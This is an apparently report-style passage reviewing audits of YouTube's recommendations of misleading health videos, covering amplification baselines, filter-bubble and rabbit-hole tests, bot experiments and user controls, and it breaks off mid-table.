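Some researchers now replace fixed scripts with language models that decide how to react to each item. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 such accounts on X in November 2024, just after the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, education and political outlook based on US survey and census data. For every post, GPT-4o received the text and the persona, then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

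The design separates the effect of users' behaviour from the effect of their profiles. Each persona controlled 80 accounts. A quarter of them had a matching profile, while the others signalled a different age, gender or location. Because the model's instructions stayed the same, the researchers could attribute systematic differences in the feed to X's response to the profile. On average, these signals had little effect. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and the effects went in different directions. A similar audit of YouTube could test whether it recommends more videos about fake cures to older viewers than to younger ones who react to videos in the same way.

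Morosini and colleagues, who used GPT-4o agents to run accounts on X, acknowledge that the model may not react as people would, and they instructed it to respond actively to at least one post in every five. They argue that this matters little when comparing accounts run by the same persona, because any bias affects them all. It matters more for estimates of how much toxic or misleading content people see, since the model's responses affect what the platform shows next. X temporarily locked some accounts until the researchers verified their email addresses.

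Reactions to video are harder to simulate than reactions to text. In the TikTok audit of 2026, which included vaccination among its topics, a language model predicted each account's reaction from information such as a video's description and transcript. Such information leaves out much of what makes someone stop at a video. *PersonaAct* (2026) proposes agents that also process images and sound, with personas refined step by step. Such agents could replace the random choices in Papadamou and colleagues' walks.

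Agents could also make audits easier to repeat. If the personas and the model stayed fixed, a change in the results would more likely come from the platform than from the audit. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators could run a standard set of agents, and that platforms could use them to test algorithm changes before release.

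## What "amplification" means and what to compare against

An auditor needs a baseline to say that YouTube amplifies misleading videos, but people often use the word without one. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) found that some people use it to mean only that a platform showed an item, while others mean that the platform showed an item the user never asked to see.

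With a comparison, amplification becomes a ratio:

amplification = share of misleading videos in the recommendations / share under the baseline

A ratio above 1 means the recommender amplifies misleading videos relative to that baseline, and a ratio below 1 means it dilutes them. Some researchers subtract 1 and report a percentage. For example, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) reports an amplification of 167% for Canada's Conservatives, which means the party's tweets reached 2.67 times as many people on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, after adjusting for the size of the two groups.

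A year after their first article, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani proposed a stricter definition of amplification in *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023). They defined it as the change in what people see under one algorithm compared with another, "holding user behavior constant". That condition is hard to meet because people behave differently when their recommendations change. Stray and colleagues also argue that no baseline is neutral, so researchers should name the one they use and preferably try several.

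### One home feed, six baselines

The audit by Papadamou and colleagues has enough data to show how much the choice of baseline matters. In December 2020, 9.8% of the distinct videos on the home feed of their pseudoscience account were pseudoscience. The table divides that figure by each baseline the study reports.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Pseudoscience under the baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
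| Browser with no account | Does watch history bring more of it? | 1.9% | 5.2 |
| Subscriptions only, in date order | Does ranking add to what the viewer signed up for? | Not measured | – |
| The account's search results on four topics | Does the home feed offer more than searching would? | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| Labelled videos on the same topics | Does YouTube favour misleading videos over others on the subject? | 23.1% | 0.4 |
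| The account's own watch history | Does the feed contain more of it than the viewer chose? | About 100% | 0.1 |
| The same viewer without recommendations | Does the recommender change what this person watches? | Not measured | – |

YouTube amplified pseudoscience fivefold compared with a browser that had no account, but diluted it tenfold compared with the account's watch history, which was almost entirely pseudoscience. Over 90% of the account's feed was something else. The share of pseudoscience in the feed was 8% of the way from 1.9%, which a feed that ignored watch history would have contained, to about 100%, which a feed that copied it would have contained. Liu and colleagues call this kind of effect a "stain" rather than a filter bubble, because other subjects still fill much of the feed.

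A browser with no account is an imperfect baseline because YouTube chooses its videos too. The ratio of 5.2 therefore measures the effect of watch history, not of the recommender as a whole. If YouTube showed everyone a lot of pseudoscience, the ratio would be close to 1 even though the problem would be worse. Visits to other sites may also affect what YouTube recommends to such a browser. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sent 100 automated browsers to news sites. Afterwards, YouTube's recommendations were slightly more similar to claims that PolitiFact's fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical. The increase did not appear with private browsing. Auditors can no longer calculate this ratio for the home feed, since YouTube now leaves it empty for viewers with no history.

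A chronological feed made a good baseline on Twitter. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, and Huszár and colleagues compared nearly two million of those accounts with a sample of the rest. Mainstream right-wing parties gained more from ranking than mainstream left-wing parties in six of seven countries, but far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. YouTube does not appear to have published a similar experiment. Stray and colleagues point out that a list of every new YouTube video in date order would be useless. A list from subscribed channels would be usable but would favour channels that post often.

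Subscriptions also reflect earlier recommendations. Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* illustrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests came from the same distribution. The ranking gave some accounts an undeserved boost, and users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, the simulation compared the ranked feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts. When the boost was large, the measured amplification was barely above 1, and when it was small, the favoured accounts even appeared to be diluted, because users had already followed so many of them that the baseline was full of their posts. Similarly, if someone subscribes to an anti-vaccine channel because it appeared on the home feed, a subscriptions-only baseline will count that channel as if the person had chosen it without the algorithm's influence.

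Search is a more natural baseline for the up-next list than for the home feed, because people often search for a video and then keep watching. In the anti-vaccination searches, 18.0% of the pseudoscience account's results were pseudoscience, compared with 3.6% of the videos on its walks through the recommendations. For the browser with no account, the share fell from 15.0% to 0.7%. The recommendations probably moved on to other subjects as well as to better videos. Search is also not a neutral baseline, because YouTube ranks its results too.

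The comparison with all videos on a topic is the weakest in the table, because a home feed also contains music and sport. In a like-for-like comparison, the pseudoscience account's 18.0% in anti-vaccination searches was a little below the 21.7% in the labelled anti-vaccination videos. But the researchers had collected those videos through YouTube's search and recommendations, so they were not a random sample of existing videos.

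Even an ordinary recommender tends to show people a smaller share of sensitive content than they choose for themselves. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested several recommenders on two collections of items that carry warnings, for example about blood and gore. The most personalised ones reduced the share of such items relative to users' own choices. Amplification was greatest when recommending the most popular items in one collection and random items in the other, since both methods ignore what a user avoids.

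### Large ratios and small amounts

A ratio does not measure how much misleading content a viewer sees. In Papadamou and colleagues' data, the pseudoscience account's home feed had 7.9 percentage points more pseudoscience than that of the browser with no account. Its anti-vaccination search results had 8 points more than the science account's (18.0% against 10.0%). The gaps are almost equal, but the ratio is 5.2 for the home feed and 1.8 for the search results. In the anti-vaccination walks, the ratio between the pseudoscience account and the browser was also about five (3.6% against 0.7%), but the gap was only 3 points.

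Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is small. If the classifier wrongly passed 2% of the other videos on each home feed, as the researchers' check suggested it might have, the shares would be 11.6% and 3.9%. The ratio would fall from 5.2 to 3.0, but the gap between the shares would hardly change.

Subtracting avoids this problem but can favor authors who already appear often. Milli and colleagues measured how much Twitter amplified each author by subtracting the number of the author's tweets in the chronological feeds from the number in the ranked feeds. By that measure, an author who goes from 100 appearances to 110 gains more than one who goes from 1 to 5. An audit that reports both shares lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

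A small share of recommendations can still reach many people. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated browsers on political videos. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, never supplied more than 2.5% of the recommendations, yet 36.1% of the browsers were recommended at least one video from them. Total viewing time can also be large. As a hypothetical example, if misleading health videos made up 0.1% of the 700 million hours a day that Chaslot attributed to recommendations, people would spend 700,000 hours a day on them, even though a 0.1% share would look negligible in an audit.

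### Bots that copy real viewers

To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers would need to know what the same person would have watched without it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) came closest to that comparison, but it studied political videos, not health videos. Its viewing records date from October 2021 to December 2022, and its bots ran in early 2023.

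They took the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, supplied by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, and cut them into sequences of 120 consecutive YouTube videos. They chose 125 sequences, 32 from people who watched centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right news to varying degrees. For each sequence, four bots, each signed in to its own Google account, watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

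Then the bots parted ways. The control bot watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three stopped imitating the person and relied on YouTube:

- one always played the top video in the up-next list
- one picked at random from the first 30 videos in that list
- one picked at random from the first 15 videos on the home feed

Because identical accounts can get different recommendations, the researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most sequences, for a total of 1,304 runs.

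Each video received the partisan score of its channel, where zero is neutral, positive scores lean right and the standard deviation is 0.08. The researchers then calculated

preference = score of the person's videos − score of the recommender's videos

For a right-wing viewer, a positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender did. The results were 0.029 for the top up-next video, 0.016 for random up-next videos and 0.047 for the home feed, which equal between a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation. These are a statistical model's starting values, before it accounts for a viewer's history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09. The moderating effect therefore came mainly from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For centrists the gap was small, with an effect size below 0.2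 in the study's 2023 preprint by Hosseinmardi and colleagues.

The gap did not change over the 60 videos, so the recommender did not lead the bots step by step towards the extremes. The results were similar for far-left viewers. They were also similar when the researchers made the bots of the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribe to the three channels they had visited most. Some viewers had watched a burst of two to four far-right videos just before the bots separated. They went on to watch more partisan videos than the recommender offered, which suggests the burst reflected a change in their interests rather than a reaction by YouTube.

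Like the tenfold dilution on the pseudoscience account's home feed, this is a comparison with what the viewer chose. Watch history still made a difference. In a second experiment, based on 44 far-right viewers, bots that kept watching far-right videos kept receiving partisan recommendations. Other bots switched to a centrist's history after 30 videos. Their up-next lists became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 more videos, but a few far-right videos were still on their home feeds after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the home feed took longer to change, but the up-next list changed just as fast.

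### Objections to the bots

Real viewers don't choose videos the way these bots did. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show that this difference can change the result. The model had 600 users, 600 items on five political topics, and a recommender that suggested what similar users had consumed. When users started with a far-right item and then picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they consumed extreme items less often than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue.

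If YouTube works like that model, random bots exaggerate amplification, which strengthens Hosseinmardi and colleagues' finding that there was none. But choosing at random can also hide amplification. Suppose 10% of the videos on a home feed promote false cures. A bot that picks at random will watch one 10% of the time. A believer who picks one whenever it appears will watch one 79% of the time if the feed shows 15 videos (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The believer might have found the same videos through search, but the experiment had no bot that could only search. AI agents like those Morosini and colleagues ran on X might choose more as a believer would.

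YouTube also influenced the control bot's history. The real people had been using the recommender all along, so their "preferences" include any tastes it had helped to form, as in the Knight simulation. One reply is that the control bot followed a mixture of taste and recommendations, while the other bots followed recommendations alone. If recommendations had been pulling people outwards more strongly than their own tastes, the other bots should have ended up further out, and they did not. This reply holds for the experiment's 60 videos, but it does not rule out that recommendations helped to form those tastes years earlier, particularly before YouTube changed its system in 2019.

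Averages may also hide effects on a few vulnerable people. The study partly addresses this objection because it oversampled heavy far-right viewers, who made up about 1% of the histories, and found the strongest moderating effect among them. But these people already watched far-right videos heavily, and critics may worry most about people who are just starting. The study had only 32 histories from centrists. If the recommender drew in one centrist in 100, there would be a 72% chance that the 32 included no such person.

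The experiment also measures only short-run effects, because the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Over longer periods, creators adapt to the algorithm. Stray and colleagues give the example of Facebook, where some publishers turned to sensational crime stories after the company reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics.

### What a health version would need

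Researchers would first have difficulty finding the viewers. Of the 24,871 histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues took from Nielsen's records, only 144, from 90 people, contained heavy far-right viewing. Heavy viewers of videos promoting false cancer cures may be rarer still, so researchers would have to recruit them or use a much larger panel. They would also need people with new health worries, such as new parents or recently diagnosed patients.

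The records would have to cover phones, which Nielsen's desktop panel left out, and the Shorts feed. On Shorts, the bots would have to match a person's watch time almost to the second. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), bots that watched political videos longer when the videos matched an assigned interest received more relevant videos over the next 50 steps than bots that watched every video for three seconds. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots watched each video for half as long as the real person did, up to ten minutes.

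Labelling would be harder too. A political channel usually leans one way, so a single score per channel is a tolerable shortcut, but a doctor's channel may mix sound advice with one false claim, so researchers would have to judge each video. The bots in the political study watched 201,915 videos. At that scale, software would have to do most of the labelling, and people would have to check the videos it flagged. Researchers would have to report misleading videos both as a share of all recommendations and as a share of recommended health videos. The first share alone would be the same whether a recommender replaced false cures with football or with good medical advice.

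Finally, the experiment would need a bot that copies a person's searches and subscriptions but never follows a recommendation. Comparing it with the control bot would show what recommendations add to what viewers find on their own. YouTube could measure this more directly by withholding recommendations from a random sample of willing viewers, much as Twitter withheld ranking.

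## Whether watching misleading health videos brings more of them

Auditors can measure a filter bubble as a matter of degree. Let k be the number of misleading videos an account has watched, and m(k) the share of misleading videos among those YouTube then offers it. The filter bubble claim is that m(k) rises with k. In a complete bubble, m(k) would approach 100%. After Papadamou and colleagues' pseudoscience account had watched 100 misleading videos, 9.8% of the videos on its home feed were misleading.

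m(k) can rise because YouTube recommends more videos on a subject, even if it doesn't favour false claims over true ones. Suppose 1% of an account's home feed is about vaccines, and a tenth of those videos are misleading. After the account watches 20 anti-vaccine videos, 30% of its feed is about vaccines. If a tenth of those videos are still misleading, m(k) has risen from 0.1% to 3%, but it would have risen just as much if the account had watched 20 accurate vaccine videos. To separate interest in a subject from interest in false claims about it, auditors need comparison accounts that watch accurate videos on the same subject.

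Auditors also have to control which page they record, because the up-next list depends mainly on the video that is playing.

### The 2019 audit and its vaccine exception

In mid-2019, Hussein and colleagues used comparison accounts of this kind. For each of five topics (9/11, aircraft trails, the flat earth, the moon landing and vaccines), ten accounts watched the 20 most popular videos promoting the conspiracy theory, ten watched neutral videos and ten watched debunking videos. The researchers recorded the next video and the five below it in the up-next list beside each video, then ran searches on the topic.

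They labelled each video 1 if it promoted misinformation, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked misinformation. For lists of recommendations they averaged the labels. For search results they also calculated a score that gives more weight to higher positions:

score = Σᵣ xᵣ(n − r + 1) / [n(n + 1)/2]

xᵣ is the label of the result in position r, and n is the number of results, here ten. The score runs from −1, when every result debunks the theory, to 1, when every result promotes it. An anti-vaccine video at the top of a page of neutral results gives 10/55, or 0.18. The same video in tenth place gives 1/55, or 0.02. If the top result is an anti-vaccine video, the tenth debunks the theory and the rest are neutral, the score is 0.16, although the plain average is zero.

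The study reported a filter bubble for every topic except vaccines, but its detailed results look less uniform. The 9/11 results fit the claim best. Accounts that had watched 9/11 conspiracy videos were offered more of them than either comparison group, both as the next video and among the five recommendations below it. For the flat earth, accounts that had watched conspiracy videos were instead offered fewer of them among the five lower recommendations. For the moon landing, accounts that had watched debunking videos were also offered more conspiracy videos than accounts that had watched neutral ones.

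The videos YouTube queued after an anti-vaccine video were the most likely to debunk anti-vaccine claims. Across all the vaccine accounts, only 0.5% of the next videos and 1.2% of the five recommendations listed below them promoted anti-vaccine views. Hussein and colleagues suspected that YouTube was fixing topics selectively, after journalists had written about them.

The evidence that watch history changed vaccine search results is weaker than the evidence on recommendations. Accounts with an anti-vaccine history had a higher unweighted average misinformation score across their top 20 search results (p = 0.04), but a score that weights the top ten results by position showed no significant difference. The extra anti-vaccine videos may have been further down the page, where fewer people look.

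The shift may also have been due to chance. The researchers tested search results for five topics, and if watch history had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The test also made differences look more certain than they were because it treated about 6,500 search results as separate observations, although 30 accounts ran the same 11 searches and must have received many of the same videos.

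Hussein and colleagues also varied the accounts' age and gender. New accounts got similar search results regardless of either. Once the accounts had a watch history, men's and women's accounts differed significantly in eight comparisons, and in seven of these the men's accounts were offered more misinformation. For example, men's accounts that had watched neutral vaccine videos were offered more anti-vaccine videos than women's accounts that had done the same. But the study used only one account for each combination of age, gender and type of video, so each comparison was between four men's accounts and four women's. Differences that arise even between identical accounts could explain these results.

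### Entering and leaving a bubble in 2021

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, repeated much of this audit in March 2021 and added a second phase to test whether an account could get out of a filter bubble. Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, extended the analysis to the home feed and to changes from one video to the next, but they used the same data, so the two papers count as one experiment.

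The researchers kept the five topics and reused the earlier team's videos where YouTube still had them. Ten accounts per topic each watched 40 videos that promoted the conspiracy theory and then 40 that debunked it, playing each video for up to 30 minutes. The researchers recorded the up-next list and the home feed after every video and ran five searches after every second one. They used several accounts per topic because, in a trial run, accounts with identical settings shared only about 70% of their recommendations. In the same trial, the recommendations changed after 20 videos for some topics and after 30 or more for others.

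The table shows what the vaccine accounts received in their first ten results in each place. The shares of misleading videos include the few that promoted other conspiracy theories.

| | At the start | After 40 anti-vaccine videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-next list: misleading | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| Up-next list: debunking | 12% | 9% | 37% |
| Home feed: misleading | 4% | 10% | 3% |
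| Home feed: debunking | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Search: debunking | 60% | 61% | 67% |

The share of misleading videos in the up-next list rose more than sixfold during the first phase. The accounts were watching anti-vaccine videos at both the start and the end of the phase, so the type of video on the page can't explain the rise. However, each share is based on only about 200 recommendations (ten from each of two videos for ten accounts). In percentage points, the rise was larger for the 9/11 topic, from 14% to 43%. The lists for the other three topics did not change significantly.

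The home feed also offered the vaccine accounts more misleading videos, but Srba and colleagues found no significant change in the average label, because debunking videos increased too and cancelled them out. This is a drawback of averaging labels that run from −1 to 1. An account that is offered one video promoting a false cure and one debunking it gets the same average as an account that is offered two cooking videos.

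The home feed figures are also less reliable, because a classifier labelled most of those videos. In tests, it wrongly labelled about 4% of neutral videos and 9% of debunking ones as misleading. At those rates, errors alone would make about 5% of the feed look misleading, both at the start and after the anti-vaccine videos. Errors could therefore account for all of the 4% at the start, but not for the rise to 10%.

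Search results did not move towards anti-vaccine videos. The researchers used the score that accounts for position, which had shown no effect in 2019 either, so the two audits had the same result on that measure. Tomlein and colleagues found that the small improvement in vaccine search results during the debunking phase was significant, but Srba and colleagues found that it was not.

Srba and colleagues measured the speed of change by drawing a straight line from the average label at the start of each phase to the average at the end, then adding up the gaps between that line and the actual values after each video. During the anti-vaccine phase, the up-next list changed a little later than it would have along the line. During the debunking phase it changed much faster, and most of the change came with the first debunking video. Its average label in that phase was typically about 0.29 below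 the line, although the change over the whole phase was only about 0.41.

That jump reflects the video being watched more than the account's watch history. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the researchers recorded the recommendations beside a conspiracy video at the end of the first phase and beside a debunking video at the end of the second. When Liu's team recorded recommendations beside the same video each time, none of their attempts to reduce recommendations on a topic changed the list significantly. Someone who keeps watching anti-vaccine videos can therefore expect to find others beside them, whatever else is in their watch history.

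The home feed is a fairer test of whether an account can leave a bubble, because no video is playing. For the vaccine accounts, misleading videos fell back from 10% to 3% of the feed. But debunking videos came to fill more than half of it, so most of the feed was still about vaccines. That might suit a parent deciding about vaccination, but not someone who wants to stop thinking about it.

Neither phase had comparison accounts that watched neutral videos for the same length of time, so part of the rise in misleading videos may have come from a greater interest in vaccines generally. The audit also predates PLUM, so an account might enter or leave a bubble faster or slower today.

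### What changed between 2019 and 2021

Tomlein and colleagues expected to find less misinformation than the earlier team had, because YouTube had announced several measures against it. They found no significant change across all five topics combined. The moon landing recommendations improved, with more debunking videos, but the vaccine results got worse. The table compares accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos in the two audits.

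| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Next video: misleading | 1% | 11% |
| Next video: debunking | 77% | 19% |
| First six recommendations: misleading | 1% | 8% |
| First six recommendations: debunking | 29% | 9% |
| Top ten search results: debunking | 85% | 61% |

By 2021, the 2019 exception had largely disappeared, and YouTube no longer followed most anti-vaccine videos with a debunking one. The 2021 accounts had watched 40 anti-vaccine videos instead of 20, which could help explain the increase in misleading recommendations. The extra viewing is unlikely to explain the loss of debunking videos, because they made up only 12% of the first ten recommendations when those accounts had barely begun watching.

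The researchers suspected that new videos caused much of the change. By March 2021 the pandemic had led to a large number of videos about vaccines, many of them neutral news reports, and neutral videos rose from 12% to 35% of the vaccine search results. New videos affected searches on other topics too. Searches for "chemtrails", for example, returned videos about a new Lana Del Rey song with that word in its title. Outside auditors cannot tell whether YouTube weakened its measures or new uploads diluted their effect.

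The two teams also labelled videos slightly differently. When the second team relabelled the first team's videos, its labels agreed with the originals with a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.82 between members of the second team. That difference is too small to explain the fall from 77% to 19%.

### Abortion videos in 2022

*Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* examined YouTube's recommendations about abortion. In July 2022, weeks after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, YouTube said it would remove videos that gave instructions for unsafe abortions or made false claims about abortion's safety. The researchers collected their data after that announcement, using six Google accounts. They gave four of the accounts a watch history of 70 to 130 videos, each on a single theme: feminism, opposition to feminism, medicine, or conspiracy theories such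 as the flat earth. The other two had no history.

The researchers then used the accounts to search for abortion videos and follow the recommendations. The conspiracy account, the medical account and one of the accounts without a history started with searches likely to return false claims, such as "abortion causes cancer" and "abortion reversal pills". Across all six accounts, the researchers collected more than 38,000 recommendations for 11,174 different videos. They kept only videos with "abortion" in the title.

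The researchers treated the recommendations as a network in which each video links to the videos YouTube recommended beside it. They ranked the videos by six measures of how central each one was, such as how many other videos led to it, and labelled only the top 1% for each account. This gave about 58 to 75 videos for each of the three accounts that tested misinformation. Only 4% of these videos were misleading. Many more debunked false claims, though the medical account was offered the fewest debunking videos.

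Watch history made little difference. Any two accounts in the same half of the experiment had between 77% and 84% of their videos in common, though often in a different order. The experiment tested whether an interest in flat-earth videos would bring false claims about abortion. None of the accounts had watched misleading videos about abortion, so the result is not evidence against filter bubbles in general and doesn't show whether watching such videos brings more of them.

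The accounts' histories were also short compared with the large number of abortion videos they watched afterward. The researchers acknowledge that these videos may have outweighed the histories. The accounts watched each abortion video for about ten seconds on average, and a system that uses viewing time as a signal may treat such short views as a lack of interest.

The low share of misleading videos is more informative, but it applies only to the most central videos. A false claim might more easily escape YouTube's notice in an obscure video, which fewer recommendations lead to. One person did all the labelling. Because the researchers had no data from before July 2022, they could not show that the new rules caused the result. They say that a study of how filter bubbles form would need labels for all the videos.

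### Location and activity outside YouTube

An account's location could affect how many misleading videos it is shown if YouTube recommended what was popular nearby. Hussein and colleagues ran some of their accounts through computers in states where people often searched YouTube for a topic and in states where they rarely did (Montana and South Carolina for vaccines). They found no significant difference in vaccine results, with or without a watch history. Across all topics, the only significant difference was in moon landing recommendations. The test used one account per state for each kind of history, so it could have missed modest effects. It also didn't compare countries, and in some of them YouTube may have fewer reliable videos to recommend in the local language.

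The supply of local videos seems to affect what viewers in Switzerland see. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (*Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland*, 2023) ran 48 automated browsers in May and June 2022, with searches in German about COVID-19 and the Holocaust. Both Google and YouTube favoured journalistic sources, but in search these came mostly from outside Switzerland, usually from Germany. A Swiss viewer's health information may depend on what German broadcasters publish.

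The Swiss audit also tested whether the websites people visit affect what they are shown. Before each search, most of the browsers visited five political websites that were left-wing, centre-left, centre-right or right-wing, and a control group visited none. The visits had little effect, but the sites belonged to parties, politicians and newspapers, so the audit did not test the effect of reading an anti-vaccine blog. The search wording and the date mattered more. Phrases such as "corona vaccination microchip" brought up more misinformation than "corona vaccination". Few YouTube results supported misinformation, but the people who labelled them watched only the first three minutes of each video, so they would have missed false claims made later.

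*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* addressed that question more closely in 2026. Google can track people on other websites through tools that site owners install, such as its visitor statistics. The researchers used signed-out browsers, and each played a sports video so that YouTube would fill its home feed. Then, for five days, some browsers visited 20 articles a day that the fact-checkers at PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, others visited as many political news articles from the left or right, and a control group visited none. Half of the test ran in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and half in Brave, which blocks it.

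Recommendations moved slightly closer to claims that PolitiFact had rated false, but only in Chrome. The measure compares the meaning of titles and transcripts, so it detects a video's subject more easily than its position on that subject. A report that debunks a vaccine claim uses much the same words as a video that makes the claim. The first results also combine all the groups, so they don't show whether false articles had more effect than ordinary news. A home feed based on a single sports video would almost certainly move closer to the news once YouTube learned that the viewer read news.

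These results suggest that activity outside YouTube has at most a small effect compared with watching videos on the site. In the 2021 audit, watching 40 anti-vaccine videos raised the share of misleading videos in the up-next list by 11 percentage points.

### What viewers can do

YouTube has several controls that viewers can use to get rid of unwanted recommendations. In August 2022, Liu and colleagues tested them with accounts that had each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), the political left, the political right or criticism of religion. Each account then repeated one action up to 40 times. The table shows how much the topic's share of the home feed changed on average, and for how many of the four topics it fell significantly.

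| Action | Average change | Topics with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | 4 |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% | 3 |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 |
| Dislike the videos already watched | −45% | 2 |
| Watch neutral news videos | −38% | 2 |
| Dislike a recommended video | −30% | 2 |
| Only refresh the page | +32% | 0 |

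"Not interested" cut the share of videos critical of religion, for example, from 42% to 2%. It reduced recommendations both from channels the account had clicked on and from channels it hadn't. After accounts used "Don't recommend channel", almost all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels. Deleting videos worked nearly as well as "Not interested" for the three political topics, but it reduced the share of videos critical of religion only from 32% to 24%. Each figure comes from 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so small differences between the controls could be due to chance.

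No one in this experiment rejected a health video, and the most effective button, "Not interested", may have a drawback for such videos. It seems to act on the whole subject, so a cancer patient who clicks it on a false cure might also lose good videos about cancer. "Don't recommend channel" is more precise if all of a channel's videos are misleading, but less so if the channel belongs to a doctor who is usually right. Every control also depends on the viewer recognising a video as unwanted, which someone who believes in the cure will not do.

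In Ricks and McCrosky's study for Mozilla, a browser extension pressed YouTube's buttons for volunteers, and the controls ranked differently. According to Liu and colleagues, "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective at preventing recommendations similar to videos the volunteers had rejected. The studies measured different things, since Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos on any subject, while the automated accounts tried to remove one subject. In interviews and surveys, the volunteers generally described the controls as ineffective and said results took sustained effort.

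Many people don't know that the better controls exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers to match the country's YouTube users. While 94% knew about the dislike button, only 56% knew about "Not interested" and 35% about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested", 83% had used it to try to stop them. The placement of the buttons may partly explain the low awareness, since Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject videos when the button was clearly visible on each one instead of hidden in a menu.

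Viewers can also reset their recommendations by clearing their history. Tomlein and colleagues watched five videos on each of a few topics, cleared the account's entire history and then found no trace of those videos in the home feed, the up-next list or search. They did not report the same check for a history of hundreds of videos. Clearing the history and turning it off leaves the home feed empty.

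## Whether recommendations lead from reliable health videos to misleading ones

A filter bubble affects someone who already watches misleading videos. In a rabbit hole, the viewer starts with an ordinary or reliable video, keeps following recommendations, and finds a larger share of misleading videos at each step. An audit can therefore test for a rabbit hole only by starting from videos that aren't misleading.

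Two rates matter. Let *a* be the share of misleading videos among the recommendations beside an accurate video, and *b* the share beside a misleading one. Suppose a viewer clicks at random and YouTube ignores everything except the video that is playing. If s(n) is the misleading share of the recommendations at step n, then

s(n + 1) = a · [1 − s(n)] + b · s(n)

The table uses invented rates of 1% for *a* and 50% for *b*.

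| Step | Misleading share, starting from an accurate video | Misleading share, starting from a misleading video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Both columns describe the same recommender, and both approach 2%. An auditor would find many misleading videos at first by starting from misleading ones, but hardly any by starting from accurate ones. The share in the middle column rises, but too little to matter to most viewers. A serious rabbit hole would occur only if *a* were large or grew as YouTube learned from each click.

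### Crawls of vaccine videos

The first researchers to study whether recommendations lead from reliable vaccine videos to misleading ones used network crawls. They chose seed videos, used YouTube's API to collect the recommendations for each one, then collected the recommendations for those videos, and so on. This produced a network in which each video is a point and each recommendation is an arrow to another video. A crawl can easily cover thousands of videos, but the API's recommendations don't reflect a viewer's watch history, and every arrow counts the same however many people follow it.

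In an early vaccine crawl, presented in the 2017 conference paper *Examining sentiments and popularity of pro- and anti-vaccination videos on YouTube*, Song and Gruzd collected 9,489 recommended videos from 250 seeds. Of these, 1,984 were about vaccination. About 65% of the vaccination videos opposed vaccines, 21% supported them and 14% were neutral. Anti-vaccine videos made up about 14% of all the recommended videos collected.

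They also found that anti-vaccine videos had higher closeness centrality, which measures how few steps separate a video from the others:

closeness = (N − 1) / (sum of the distances to the other N − 1 videos)

A video's closeness score is 1 if it is one step from every other video, and about 0.25 if it is four steps away on average. Song and Gruzd took the result to suggest that watching one anti-vaccine video will probably lead to more. However, closeness measures the distance to all videos, not only anti-vaccine ones. In a network where two thirds of the videos are anti-vaccine, any well-connected video is close to many of them. Closeness is also weak evidence on whether pro-vaccine videos lead to anti-vaccine ones.

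In a follow-up crawl published in 2020, the same group found almost the reverse, with 65% of the vaccine videos in favour and 20% against. The Social Media Lab, Gruzd's research group in Toronto, suggested that YouTube had made anti-vaccine videos less visible in 2019 by changing its recommender and cutting off advertising income from harmful videos. But anti-vaccine videos still tended to lead to other anti-vaccine videos rather than pro-vaccine ones, so *b* remained high.

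In their crawl of November 2019, Tang and colleagues took six recommendations from each video and compared four starting points.

| Starting point | Videos collected | About vaccines | Anti-vaccine | Anti-vaccine share of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for pro-vaccine phrases | 283 | 41 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Searches for anti-vaccine phrases | 354 | 40 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Vaccine conspiracy videos | 483 | 70 | 36 | 7.5% |
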